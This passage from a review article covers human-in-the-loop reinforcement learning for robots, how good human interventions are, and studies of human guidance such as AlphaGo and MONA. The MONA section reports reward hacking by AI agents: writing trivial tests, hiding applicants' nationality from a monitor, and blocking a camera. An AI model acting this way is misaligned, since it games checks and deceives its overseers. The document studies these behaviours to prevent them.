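min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here δ is how much worse the agent's action can be than the overseer's before the overseer steps in, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. The first term depends only on the better of the two policies, so good judgement can make up for poor control. If δ is 0.01, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.97, the second term is about 0.17.

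With a real operator, RLIF took 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in every test. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of tests. But if an operator mistakes a good new method for an error, the agent gets −1 for the attempt and has no reward for success that could offset the penalty.

Res-HIL keeps the success reward of 10, and its largest penalty before a takeover is only 0.05. On the easy peg task, the agent reached 100% success in 8 minutes with these penalties. Without them, it was at 92% after half an hour and still needed frequent help.

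#### PACT

Liu, Liu and colleagues' own method, PACT, is meant to find the mistake and correct its value. A small network trained on the demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete. If estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the start of a mistake. The marked stretch ends when estimated progress rises for several steps in a row, or at the takeover if that never happens.

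PACT then compares the critic's estimate for the agent's action at the moment of the takeover with its estimate for the person's. If the agent's is higher, PACT lowers the targets for the marked steps by up to the difference. If the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the target for the last marked step falls by the full 0.1, the target for a step halfway through by about 0.02, and the target for the first by about 0.005. Later steps lose more because they are more likely to have caused the takeover. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the agent's.

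Across the five tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. Humans controlled 32.3% of steps instead of 47.1%, and training took an average of 63 minutes instead of 81. On one insertion task, the full method reached 90% success after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the correction to the critic.

Its value estimates are not clearly more accurate, though. They were 0.04 to 0.15 below the recorded rewards, and on four of the five tasks they were further from those rewards than HIL-SERL's. Lower estimates may be right, since the robot would have earned less without the rescue, but nobody measured how much less.

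PACT also assumes that the person's action is better and that a fall in progress is a bad sign. The policy described earlier for inserting reinforcing bars sometimes had to back out and try again. If an operator interrupted it while it was backing out, PACT could lower the value of that movement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their progress estimate can be wrong for tasks with backward or repeated movements.

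#### ReF-HIL

When a person takes over and finishes the task, *ReF-HIL* stores only the person's part of the episode as a successful example. A second critic learns from these examples, the demonstrations and some marked failures. The main critic is penalised if it values the recommended action in situations from the successful examples below the second critic's estimate. It also learns to rank up to ten of the agent's actions before each intervention below the recommended ones. Operators can mark states from which recovery is impossible, and the program then gives those states the value of never succeeding.

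This guidance also helps with the opposite error, in which the critic undervalues good actions far from the end of a task. After five minutes of training, the average error in the critic's estimates along a successful cable-laying attempt was 0.136 with the guidance and 0.648 without it.

ReF-HIL adds a Human Action Fence, a range of actions similar to those people have taken in the same situation. The agent can choose freely inside the fence, but the program always assigns actions outside it a lower value than the recommended human-like action. The fence raised success on cable laying by 18.3 percentage points, but on a gear assembly task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the average length of an attempt. A similar fence would probably exclude any good solution that looks very different from what people do.

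Keeping the agent even closer to the person did more harm. In a cable-laying task, the researchers added a penalty for departing from the recommended action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, the agent succeeded in 45% of attempts with the penalty and 90% without it. The researchers ran each version only once.

### Why other groups report lower success for HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL has done much worse in some later studies than in the original experiments. The table gives final success rates without human help, in the same order as the tasks.

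| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Twelve skills, mostly assembly | 100% on each | HIL-SERL |
| *Res-HIL* | Easy peg, hard peg, lid, cable with two cameras, cable with three | 100%, 94%, 84%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 96%, 100%, 88%, 100% |
| Mo and colleagues | Bell, ball, sandbag | 98%, 36%, 16% | 100%, 70%, 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | Pressing, inserting, picking, placing, assembling | 85%, 73%, 67%, 55%, 10% | 95%, 90%, 95%, 70%, 62.5% |
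| *ReF-HIL* | Pushing a block, unscrewing a cap, gear, plug, cable | 16.7%, 1.7%, 6.7%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 95%, 91.7%, 95% |

Training time probably explains part of the gap. On the hard peg task in *Res-HIL*, HIL-SERL's success rate was 30% after ten minutes and 94% at the end of the 45-minute budget, so stopping early can make a slow method look like a failed one. In the original study, HIL-SERL took 2.5 hours to train on picking up and inserting a USB connector, a task similar to ReF-HIL's plug insertion. ReF-HIL reached 90% on its plug in about 41 minutes of active training. HIL-SERL might have improved with more time on that plug, but extra time doesn't always help. In the PACT experiments, it trained on the assembly task for more than two hours and reached only 10%.

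The tasks differ too. *Res-HIL* is especially useful for comparing them because the same team used the same robot and rules for intervening throughout. HIL-SERL nearly matched the original results on the pegs but never completed the cable tasks, where the robot had to go round an obstacle before inserting the end. When reward comes only at the end, the critic has to learn the value of a long series of movements from very few successes. But the original study also included tasks with several stages, so length alone does not explain the failures.

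How operators intervene may matter as much as the algorithm. Mo and colleagues tested this on the sandbag task with their own method and with SiLRI, which partly imitates people's corrections. The operator normally moved the arm back near the desired path, but in a second condition only moved it away from danger. Success fell from 68% to 52% with their own method and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI. They did not include HIL-SERL in this test, but Luo and colleagues' warning about long rescues suggests that it is also sensitive to how people intervene. The studies in the next section directly measure how good people's corrections are.

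Differences in equipment and code could also contribute. *ReF-HIL* used HIL-SERL's public code, adapted to another robot arm with a different controller. Its imitation-learning baseline beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, reversing the original result. One possible reason is that imitation learning can improve as soon as it has examples, while HIL-SERL first needs a reasonably accurate critic. But a poorly tuned HIL-SERL could produce the same pattern.

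All four later studies introduced a competing method, so their researchers had more reason to tune their own system than to tune HIL-SERL. The original team had more reason to tune HIL-SERL and knew it well. *Res-HIL* repeated each training run three times, but the error ranges in *ReF-HIL* come from repeated tests of the same policies, so they don't measure how much training runs vary. Since none of the four studies repeated the original tasks, it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

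### Correcting a pretrained policy

Newer systems often begin with a robot policy that already works sometimes, so people need to correct only its weak points. In *Res-HIL*, the starting policy for the three-camera cable task had learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 70% of tests. With human takeovers, success rose to 92% after ten minutes and later to 100%.

The paper's figures suggest that takeovers led to a better policy than imitation for roughly the same amount of an operator's time. Recording 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour, and an imitation policy trained on them reached 92%. With takeovers, 20 demonstrations would take 12 minutes at the same pace, and up to 45 minutes of supervised training would bring the total to about 57 minutes.

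Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start from a much larger vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They keep this model fixed and train a smaller policy to adjust its movements. Like HIL-SERL, their system saves corrections in both of its data stores and draws half its training data from each.

BEE also accounts for how consistent the corrections are. Suppose people's corrections to a gripper's height typically vary by 1 millimetre, while their sideways corrections vary by 10 millimetres. BEE divides each departure from the predicted correction by the typical variation and squares the result, so a 5-millimetre departure counts as 25 in height but only 0.25 sideways. The policy therefore has to stay close to people's corrections where they are consistent, with more freedom to find its own solution elsewhere.

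On three real tasks (plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a snack packet and aligning a cloth), BEE succeeded in 100%, 85% and 90% of tests, compared with 90%, 0% and 36.7% for the starting model. RLT, an earlier method that also learned from corrections, at first lowered the success rate on the charger task. It succeeded in 58.3% of tests with the same amount of new data as BEE, and needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%. Zhao and colleagues also report lower intervention rates for BEE than for RLT on all three tasks, although BEE's rate on the cloth task was still 65.3%.

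## Studies of the people who intervene

The robots in the previous section learned from whatever their operators did, so the results depend on when people step in and how well they steer. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Eight people with experience steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

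The researchers also trained a separate reference agent on each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the people's.

### When people take over

The value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen in the steps before a takeover, and this was true of every participant and every task. By the reference agent's estimates, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were almost the same in quality as its other actions, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. The protocol may have encouraged this pattern, because participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

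An overseer who intervenes only when the agent stalls gives it more freedom than one who vetoes every odd movement. But the overseer could still mistake a good method that starts slowly for a stall.

### How good the corrections were

In these tasks the only reward comes at the end, so an action that leads to success in n steps has a value of about γⁿ. The researchers therefore converted values into steps and compared the time to success after a given action with the time after the best one. The ratio averaged 3.16 for people's corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, a typical correction would take about 63.

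Most takeovers (83.0%) made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from success than it was at the start. The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the group, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the rest, the robot's action was at least as good as the one that replaced it.

People also often favoured a different way of doing the task from the one the robot learned. A person might grasp an object from the left, for example, while the robot learned to grasp it from the right. Both ways worked about 70–80% of the time. This makes the ratio of 3.16 harder to interpret. A reference agent that has mostly practised one grasp may undervalue the other, so some of what looks like clumsiness could be a difference in approach.

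### A bonus for corrected steps

If corrections are this uneven, an agent that copies them will copy many mistakes. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b, which was 0.025 in the main experiments. The program trains two critics, whose estimates move towards these targets:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

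optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic and is also weakly pulled towards the person's actions. Both critics take their estimates of future value from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus therefore raises the value of the corrected step but can't spread back to the mistake that led to the takeover.

With a single critic, it would spread. At the discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses from a takeover lasting 100 steps add up to

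0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 1.6,

which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The agent would do best by getting into trouble and waiting for help. In simulation, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The bonus is temporary in that its influence shrinks as corrected steps become a smaller share of the stored data, but it may not shrink very far in a short run. In one of the Q-OIL experiments described below, people still controlled 18.1% of all training steps.

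In a test of Q-OIL with real users, four participants supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 to 12,000 steps, which may again have been too short. On three tasks with a physical arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the comparison methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

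The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained two-armed robot, and compared it with a method that was identical except for the bonus.

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without the bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

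The coffee figures come from only ten test attempts per method.

### Hesitation at the start of a takeover

Humanoid robots are harder to correct. *ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers of a humanoid with dexterous hands. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. An operator in a virtual-reality headset then copies its pose as closely as possible and steers it with their own body. The operator can't feel what the robot touches, and the two poses never match exactly. Even highly skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time adjusting before they made progress.

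A policy trained to imitate these takeovers often moved hesitantly, and on both test tasks it succeeded less often than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It places the penalty for the robot's failure at the end of the adaptation stage, so the operator's fumbling counts towards the failure and not the rescue. The critic weights its underestimates by τ and its overestimates by 1 − τ, which moves its estimates towards the better outcomes in the data instead of the average. If τ is 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate. ROVE then marks the most promising 30% of short action sequences as good and trains the policy to favour them.

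Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. There is weaker evidence that the timing of the penalty matters. On the whiteboard task, the success rate was 65% with a longer horizon for the critic, and 50% when the researchers also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover. Each policy had 20 trials, so the difference was three trials.

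### Interventions that come too late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied how much delayed intervention harms imitation learning. Their simulated humanoid was too difficult for people to control, so a program acted as the expert and intervened with a low, average or high delay. The amount of expert data was the same for each delay. The trained policy's average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, which is about a fifth less than with low delay.

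Imitating a late rescue, such as braking just before a collision in RLIF's example, may not teach the agent to avoid the danger in the first place. In Zhu and colleagues' driving simulations with human experts, unplanned delays occurred. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time. At other times the expert saw the mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover, or took over when a crash was already unavoidable.

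To address this, they ask the expert to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor slip) to 4 (too late to save the episode). The program uses the ratings to work out which of the preceding actions to avoid. On a simulated highway, 34% of test drives with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% when the agent only imitated the takeovers. A method that treated all behaviour more than 30 steps before a takeover as good failed in every test.

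It is unclear whether delays grow as the agent improves. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to trust a better agent and become less attentive, and they built rising delays into their experiment. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that people in their earlier study stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. If that holds more generally, people would be most likely to interrupt good behaviour late in training, when the agent behaves well more often.

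Operators can step in earlier if they see what the robot is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, displayed the arm's planned path in a headset, overlaid on the real workspace. Policies trained on the resulting corrections made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements as policies trained on corrections that followed an error. Together, the preview and a new training objective raised average success from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. These policies learned by imitation, so stepping in early could not reduce their exploration. With a reinforcement learning agent, an operator who acts on a preview would block movements that nobody has seen fail.

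### Ratings that shift with the agent's behaviour

People who rate an agent while it learns also react to its recent performance. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

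The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was either bad (it crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it took a safe detour) or good (it took the shortest safe path). In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step. Participants whose dog had been bad gave that step an average rating of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

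An agent that treats such ratings as an ordinary reward will get contradictory information. MacGlashan and colleagues instead interpret a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose three actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of about +0.3. Once the agent has learned the best one, the advantage of the middle one is about −0.4. A trainer who first praises an action and later punishes it is then being consistent.

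Their algorithm, COACH, uses the ratings directly to adjust the policy. One of the researchers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The same robot sometimes unlearned a behaviour under TAMER, an earlier method that treats ratings as fixed scores. After many quick rewards for staying still, a single weaker reward lowered that behaviour's score, and the robot drove off. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

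Ratings of this kind could also discourage new methods. An agent that tries a new method will usually do worse at first than with its old one. A trainer who compares each attempt with the agent's current performance would punish those early attempts, even if the new method would eventually have been better.

### Fifty untrained trainers

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *GUIDE* that most earlier studies of real-time feedback had fewer than ten participants, who often included the designers. They recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. Participants watched the agent play and rated it continuously by moving a mouse up or down a scale. The program added this rating to the game's own reward. It also trained a network to imitate each person's ratings, and the network supplied the ratings after the person stopped.

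In the two harder games, finding a treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent through one, participants gave feedback for ten minutes and the network gave it for another ten. The agent's success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and it matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In a simple bowling game, feedback made little difference.

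The games' own rewards gave the agent almost no information until it reached its target, so any frequent and roughly accurate signal might have helped. Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-written formula that rewarded exploring and, once the target was in view, approaching it. They treat the formula as an upper limit for their method because it gives feedback without delay or error.

The feedback did not seem to narrow exploration. After two minutes of it, agents uncovered the maze faster than agents without it, though the difference disappeared later in training. This measurement used only the 15 participants who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, and they also trained better agents than the group as a whole. Scores on tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes predicted the results best, and quick reactions helped in the chasing game.

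### Inconsistency, reaction time and fatigue

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the GUIDE recordings and found that people gave very different ratings to similar behaviour, most clearly in the two maze games. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward any effort at first and expect results later. This explanation fits the experiment with the virtual dog, but the variation in ratings could also come from lapses of attention, and some participants seemed disengaged.

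Their solution relies on people being more consistent over short periods. It turns ten ratings from a five-second window into 45 pairwise comparisons, treating two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. This worked better than using the raw scores when a person's feedback was good. In a second version, models learned from all the participants voted on each comparison, which worked better than the hand-written formula. Voting removes individual quirks, but it would also override a lone participant who saw merit in an unusual approach.

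Reaction time is another source of error. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so ratings arrived 6 to 24 decisions late. The program applied each rating to the action taken six decisions earlier. Zhang and colleagues shifted ratings by two seconds in bowling and one second in the mazes. They chose these values by trying the games themselves and used them for all 50 participants, which probably put slower people at a disadvantage.

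Fatigue is harder to measure because people may also stop commenting when the agent has learned what they wanted, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people give less feedback as training goes on and that less of it is positive. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the amount of feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply in all four experimental conditions. To test whether fatigue causes such declines, researchers would have to keep the agent's behaviour constant while the trainer got tired.

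An operator's comfort can limit exploration, as it did for the safety driver in the lane-following experiment. In *Hu-bot* (Miras, Mocanu and Eiben, 2023), a person used a joystick to help a simulated wheeled robot find seven boxes. The researchers switched off the robot's random exploration during this phase because it made helping confusing and tiresome. They also found that the helper was reacting to things the robot couldn't perceive, and fixed this by showing her the view from its camera. Help improved 7 of 11 imperfect policies. The only helper was the paper's first author.

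### Simulated people

Because human sessions are slow and expensive, researchers often test their methods with a program that simulates the overseer. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three such programs with human takeovers in their data that they had not used to build the programs.

| When the simulated person steps in | Share of its takeovers that matched a real one | Share of real takeovers it predicted |
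|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| After a poor action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The third rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its takeovers happen at moments when no person stepped in. Its fitted threshold requires the value to fall by 0.158 over nine steps, so a plateau does not trigger it.

The rule for when the simulated person intervened affected which learning method looked best. When that person reacted to stalled progress, the six methods finished in exactly the same order as with real users. This match is encouraging, though it rests on four people and two tasks. Random interventions made HIL-SERL look better than it was with real users, and interventions in response to poor actions favoured imitation. When the simulated person's corrections were flawless, most methods learned quickly and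 imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were weakest.

These results weaken some of the evidence in the previous section. RLIF's simulated overseers stepped in mostly when a single action looked worse than the one they would have taken, the rule that fits real people less well. RLIF's experiments with a real operator don't have this problem, but they didn't vary the operator's skill.

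Simulated people may be adequate for simpler kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants, unlike simulated raters, often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar rewards, but agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. A rater doesn't have to act at the right moment or steer anything, so there is less to get wrong in the simulation. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) found a similarly small gap between a person's advice and a program's. An agent earned a total reward of 9,768 with one person's confident advice on about a tenth of the possible situations, compared with 9,900 with a program's advice on all of them and 698 with no advice.

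### What small groups of trained operators cannot show

All eight participants in the Q-OIL study tended to step in after a stall. If 31% of all operators behaved differently, a random sample of eight would still have a 5% chance of including none of them (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). With a sample of 50, there would be the same chance of missing a group that made up about 6% of operators. The eight were not a random sample, because they already knew how to steer robots. Beginners might step in at other moments and correct less well. The Q-OIL experiments on a physical arm used a single operator, so they can't separate the merits of the method from that person's skill.

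Another problem arises when researchers act as their own trainers, because they know how the algorithm uses feedback and can adapt to it. The COACH trainer, for example, first taught the robot to follow a ball and then used the ball to lead it to a new target, which an untrained person might not have thought to do.

None of these experiments tested whether people recognise a good solution they have never seen before. Researchers could test this by showing operators successful but unfamiliar behaviour, mixed with real failures, and counting how often they stop each. The closest existing figure is the share of corrections in which the robot's action was at least as good as the person's, but it covers familiar tasks with well-known solutions.

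## Comparisons with and without human guidance: the solutions that are lost

To find out whether guidance makes agents miss good solutions, researchers can train similar agents with more and with less of it, and look for good solutions that only the less guided agents find. The best-known comparisons come from the board game Go, where the guidance was a collection of human games. These comparisons therefore test the effect of human data, not of a person interrupting the agent.

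### Go with and without human games

According to Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*, the program began by imitating thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against different versions of itself. Google estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing Move 37, which looked like an operator's mistake. A program that only copied people would almost never play it. But AlphaGo had started by copying people, so human examples don't rule out such moves if the agent can then practise freely. People sometimes find moves this unlikely too, since Lee Sedol's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, had the same estimated probability.

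*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It was given only the rules and started by playing random moves. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 lines of play. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, so training shifts the network's suggestions towards the search's choices. Training also shifts the network's forecast towards the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network then guides a better search.

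For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur games. When tested on professional games, the human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

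Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in their table its error was higher than the self-trained network's (0.207 against 0.177). Stronger play was not always less human, since a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves slightly more often than the smaller one, at 51.3%.

The human-trained network learned only by imitation, so its defeat shows that practice works better than imitation, but not that human games hold back an agent that goes on to practise. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used handwritten descriptions of the board and quick simulated games, so the human games may explain only part of the gap, or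 none of it.

No human interrupted any of these agents, but AlphaGo Zero's training included an automatic interruption. To save computing time, the program resigned a game when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. The researchers turned off resignation in a tenth of the games and let them run to the end, so they could count the games that the program would have resigned but could have won. They set the threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%. The robot studies described earlier had no equivalent check on their operators.

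AlphaGo Zero was also trained without a veto that all previous Go programs had used. Those programs never filled in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because doing so is nearly always a blunder. AlphaGo Zero could try every legal move. The paper has no separate test of this change, so it's unclear whether the old rule had ever made programs play worse.

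AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common human corner sequences, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners and that a human teacher could have taught it at the start.

### A maze where progress leads the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, show how a sensible-looking measure of progress can hide a solution. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. One version of the search favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. Another, called novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks whose robots finished somewhere new. It scored a final position x by

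ρ(x) = (1/k) × (the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours),

where the neighbours are the final positions of other robots, past and present. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end scores close to zero. One that stops in an unvisited corridor scores well, even if it is further from the goal.

| What the search favoured | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze solved with two outer walls removed |
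|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends run close to the goal, and the only way through first leads away from it. Favouring robots that got near the goal worked no better there than choosing them at random. In the medium maze, both versions always succeeded, but the one that favoured getting near the goal needed about three times as many attempts (56,334 on average, against 18,274).

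These experiments had no human overseer, so any conclusion about one is an inference. The operators in the previous section usually took over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. An overseer who judged the maze robot by its distance from the goal, as the failed search did, would leave it alone as it drove into a dead end and interrupt it as it set off on the right route.

The inference holds only if the overseer doesn't know the way. A person who could see the whole maze would steer the robot out of the dead end, so taking over would help. A value estimate, unlike distance to the goal, rises along the detour once the agent has succeeded a few times. The risk of losing a solution is therefore greatest early in training and when the solution is as new to the person as to the agent.

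With the outer walls removed, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. An overseer who blocked every exit would in effect put the walls back. This suggests that blocking can help an agent find a solution, provided the solution isn't on the forbidden side.

### MONA: rewarding only what an overseer approves

The maze search failed because it rewarded steps that only looked like progress. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately reward steps that look good to an overseer, to keep agents from learning long plans that nobody understands.

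In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the discounted rewards that follow it. With MONA it gets credit only for

r₀ + approval,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training gives it a reason to do so only if each step looks useful at the time. MONA is a form of rating, then, with the difference that rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones.

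Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same rewards for each step. In one task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

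Suppose the agent's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set. Both sets are correct, so both earn 0.1. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by writing easier tests.

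In ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model could already solve such problems well and the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In a loan task, the agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it noted a very low ratio of debt to income. For an otherwise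 identical teacher who was English, it emphasised how little money remained. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationalities. The MONA agent scored lower, roughly the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to conceal nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still concealed it.

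The third task was a small grid world in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01, so the trick raised the score if the second box took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned the trick, and the MONA agent did not. But when the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent trained on single steps could fail at the task altogether. It then needed credit from several steps ahead, but not from so many that it would learn the trick.

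A planned experiment with bidding agents was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. For example, the programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

#### What MONA gives up

In the programming and loan tasks, MONA's agents gave up only reward that the designers didn't want them to have. None of the three tasks contained a good strategy that the overseer wouldn't have understood, so the experiments couldn't show the loss of one. Farquhar and colleagues still expect such losses. They think Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, because the move's purpose surprised the experts.

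One of their theorems helps to explain why. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn after it. The MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. But the agent gets no credit for a move that leads to reward only when followed by moves the expert would never make. If the approval reflected the best possible play instead, the agent would play perfectly, but an overseer who could give such approval would not need the agent's discoveries.

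Farquhar and colleagues suggest a looser rule, in which the overseer judges how useful an action is assuming the agent, not the overseer, will continue from there. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so this rule should allow more good strategies, although the overseer still has to see why the action helps.

Letting the overseer see the results before judging an action would help good moves that look like mistakes, such as Move 37, but it would also reward bad actions that are well disguised. The researchers tried something close to this in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based the approval on how it turned out, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes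 they thought people could still detect and correct.

### Human judgement as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, draw the opposite lesson from the same problem. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an agent's action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained on such scores can't discover a better strategy that the expert underrates, because the expert gives it low marks each time it tries. They describe the result as "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance".

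They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what the action did. For a health assistant this might be the user's resting heart rate, and for a language tutor an exam result. People can still supply the reward, but only after the action has had its effect. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who marks the recipe does not.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues from examples and reports no experiment. Its examples support a narrower claim than a general case against human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaGo also started from human games. After these starts on human data, what each system learned depended on an objective test of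 success.

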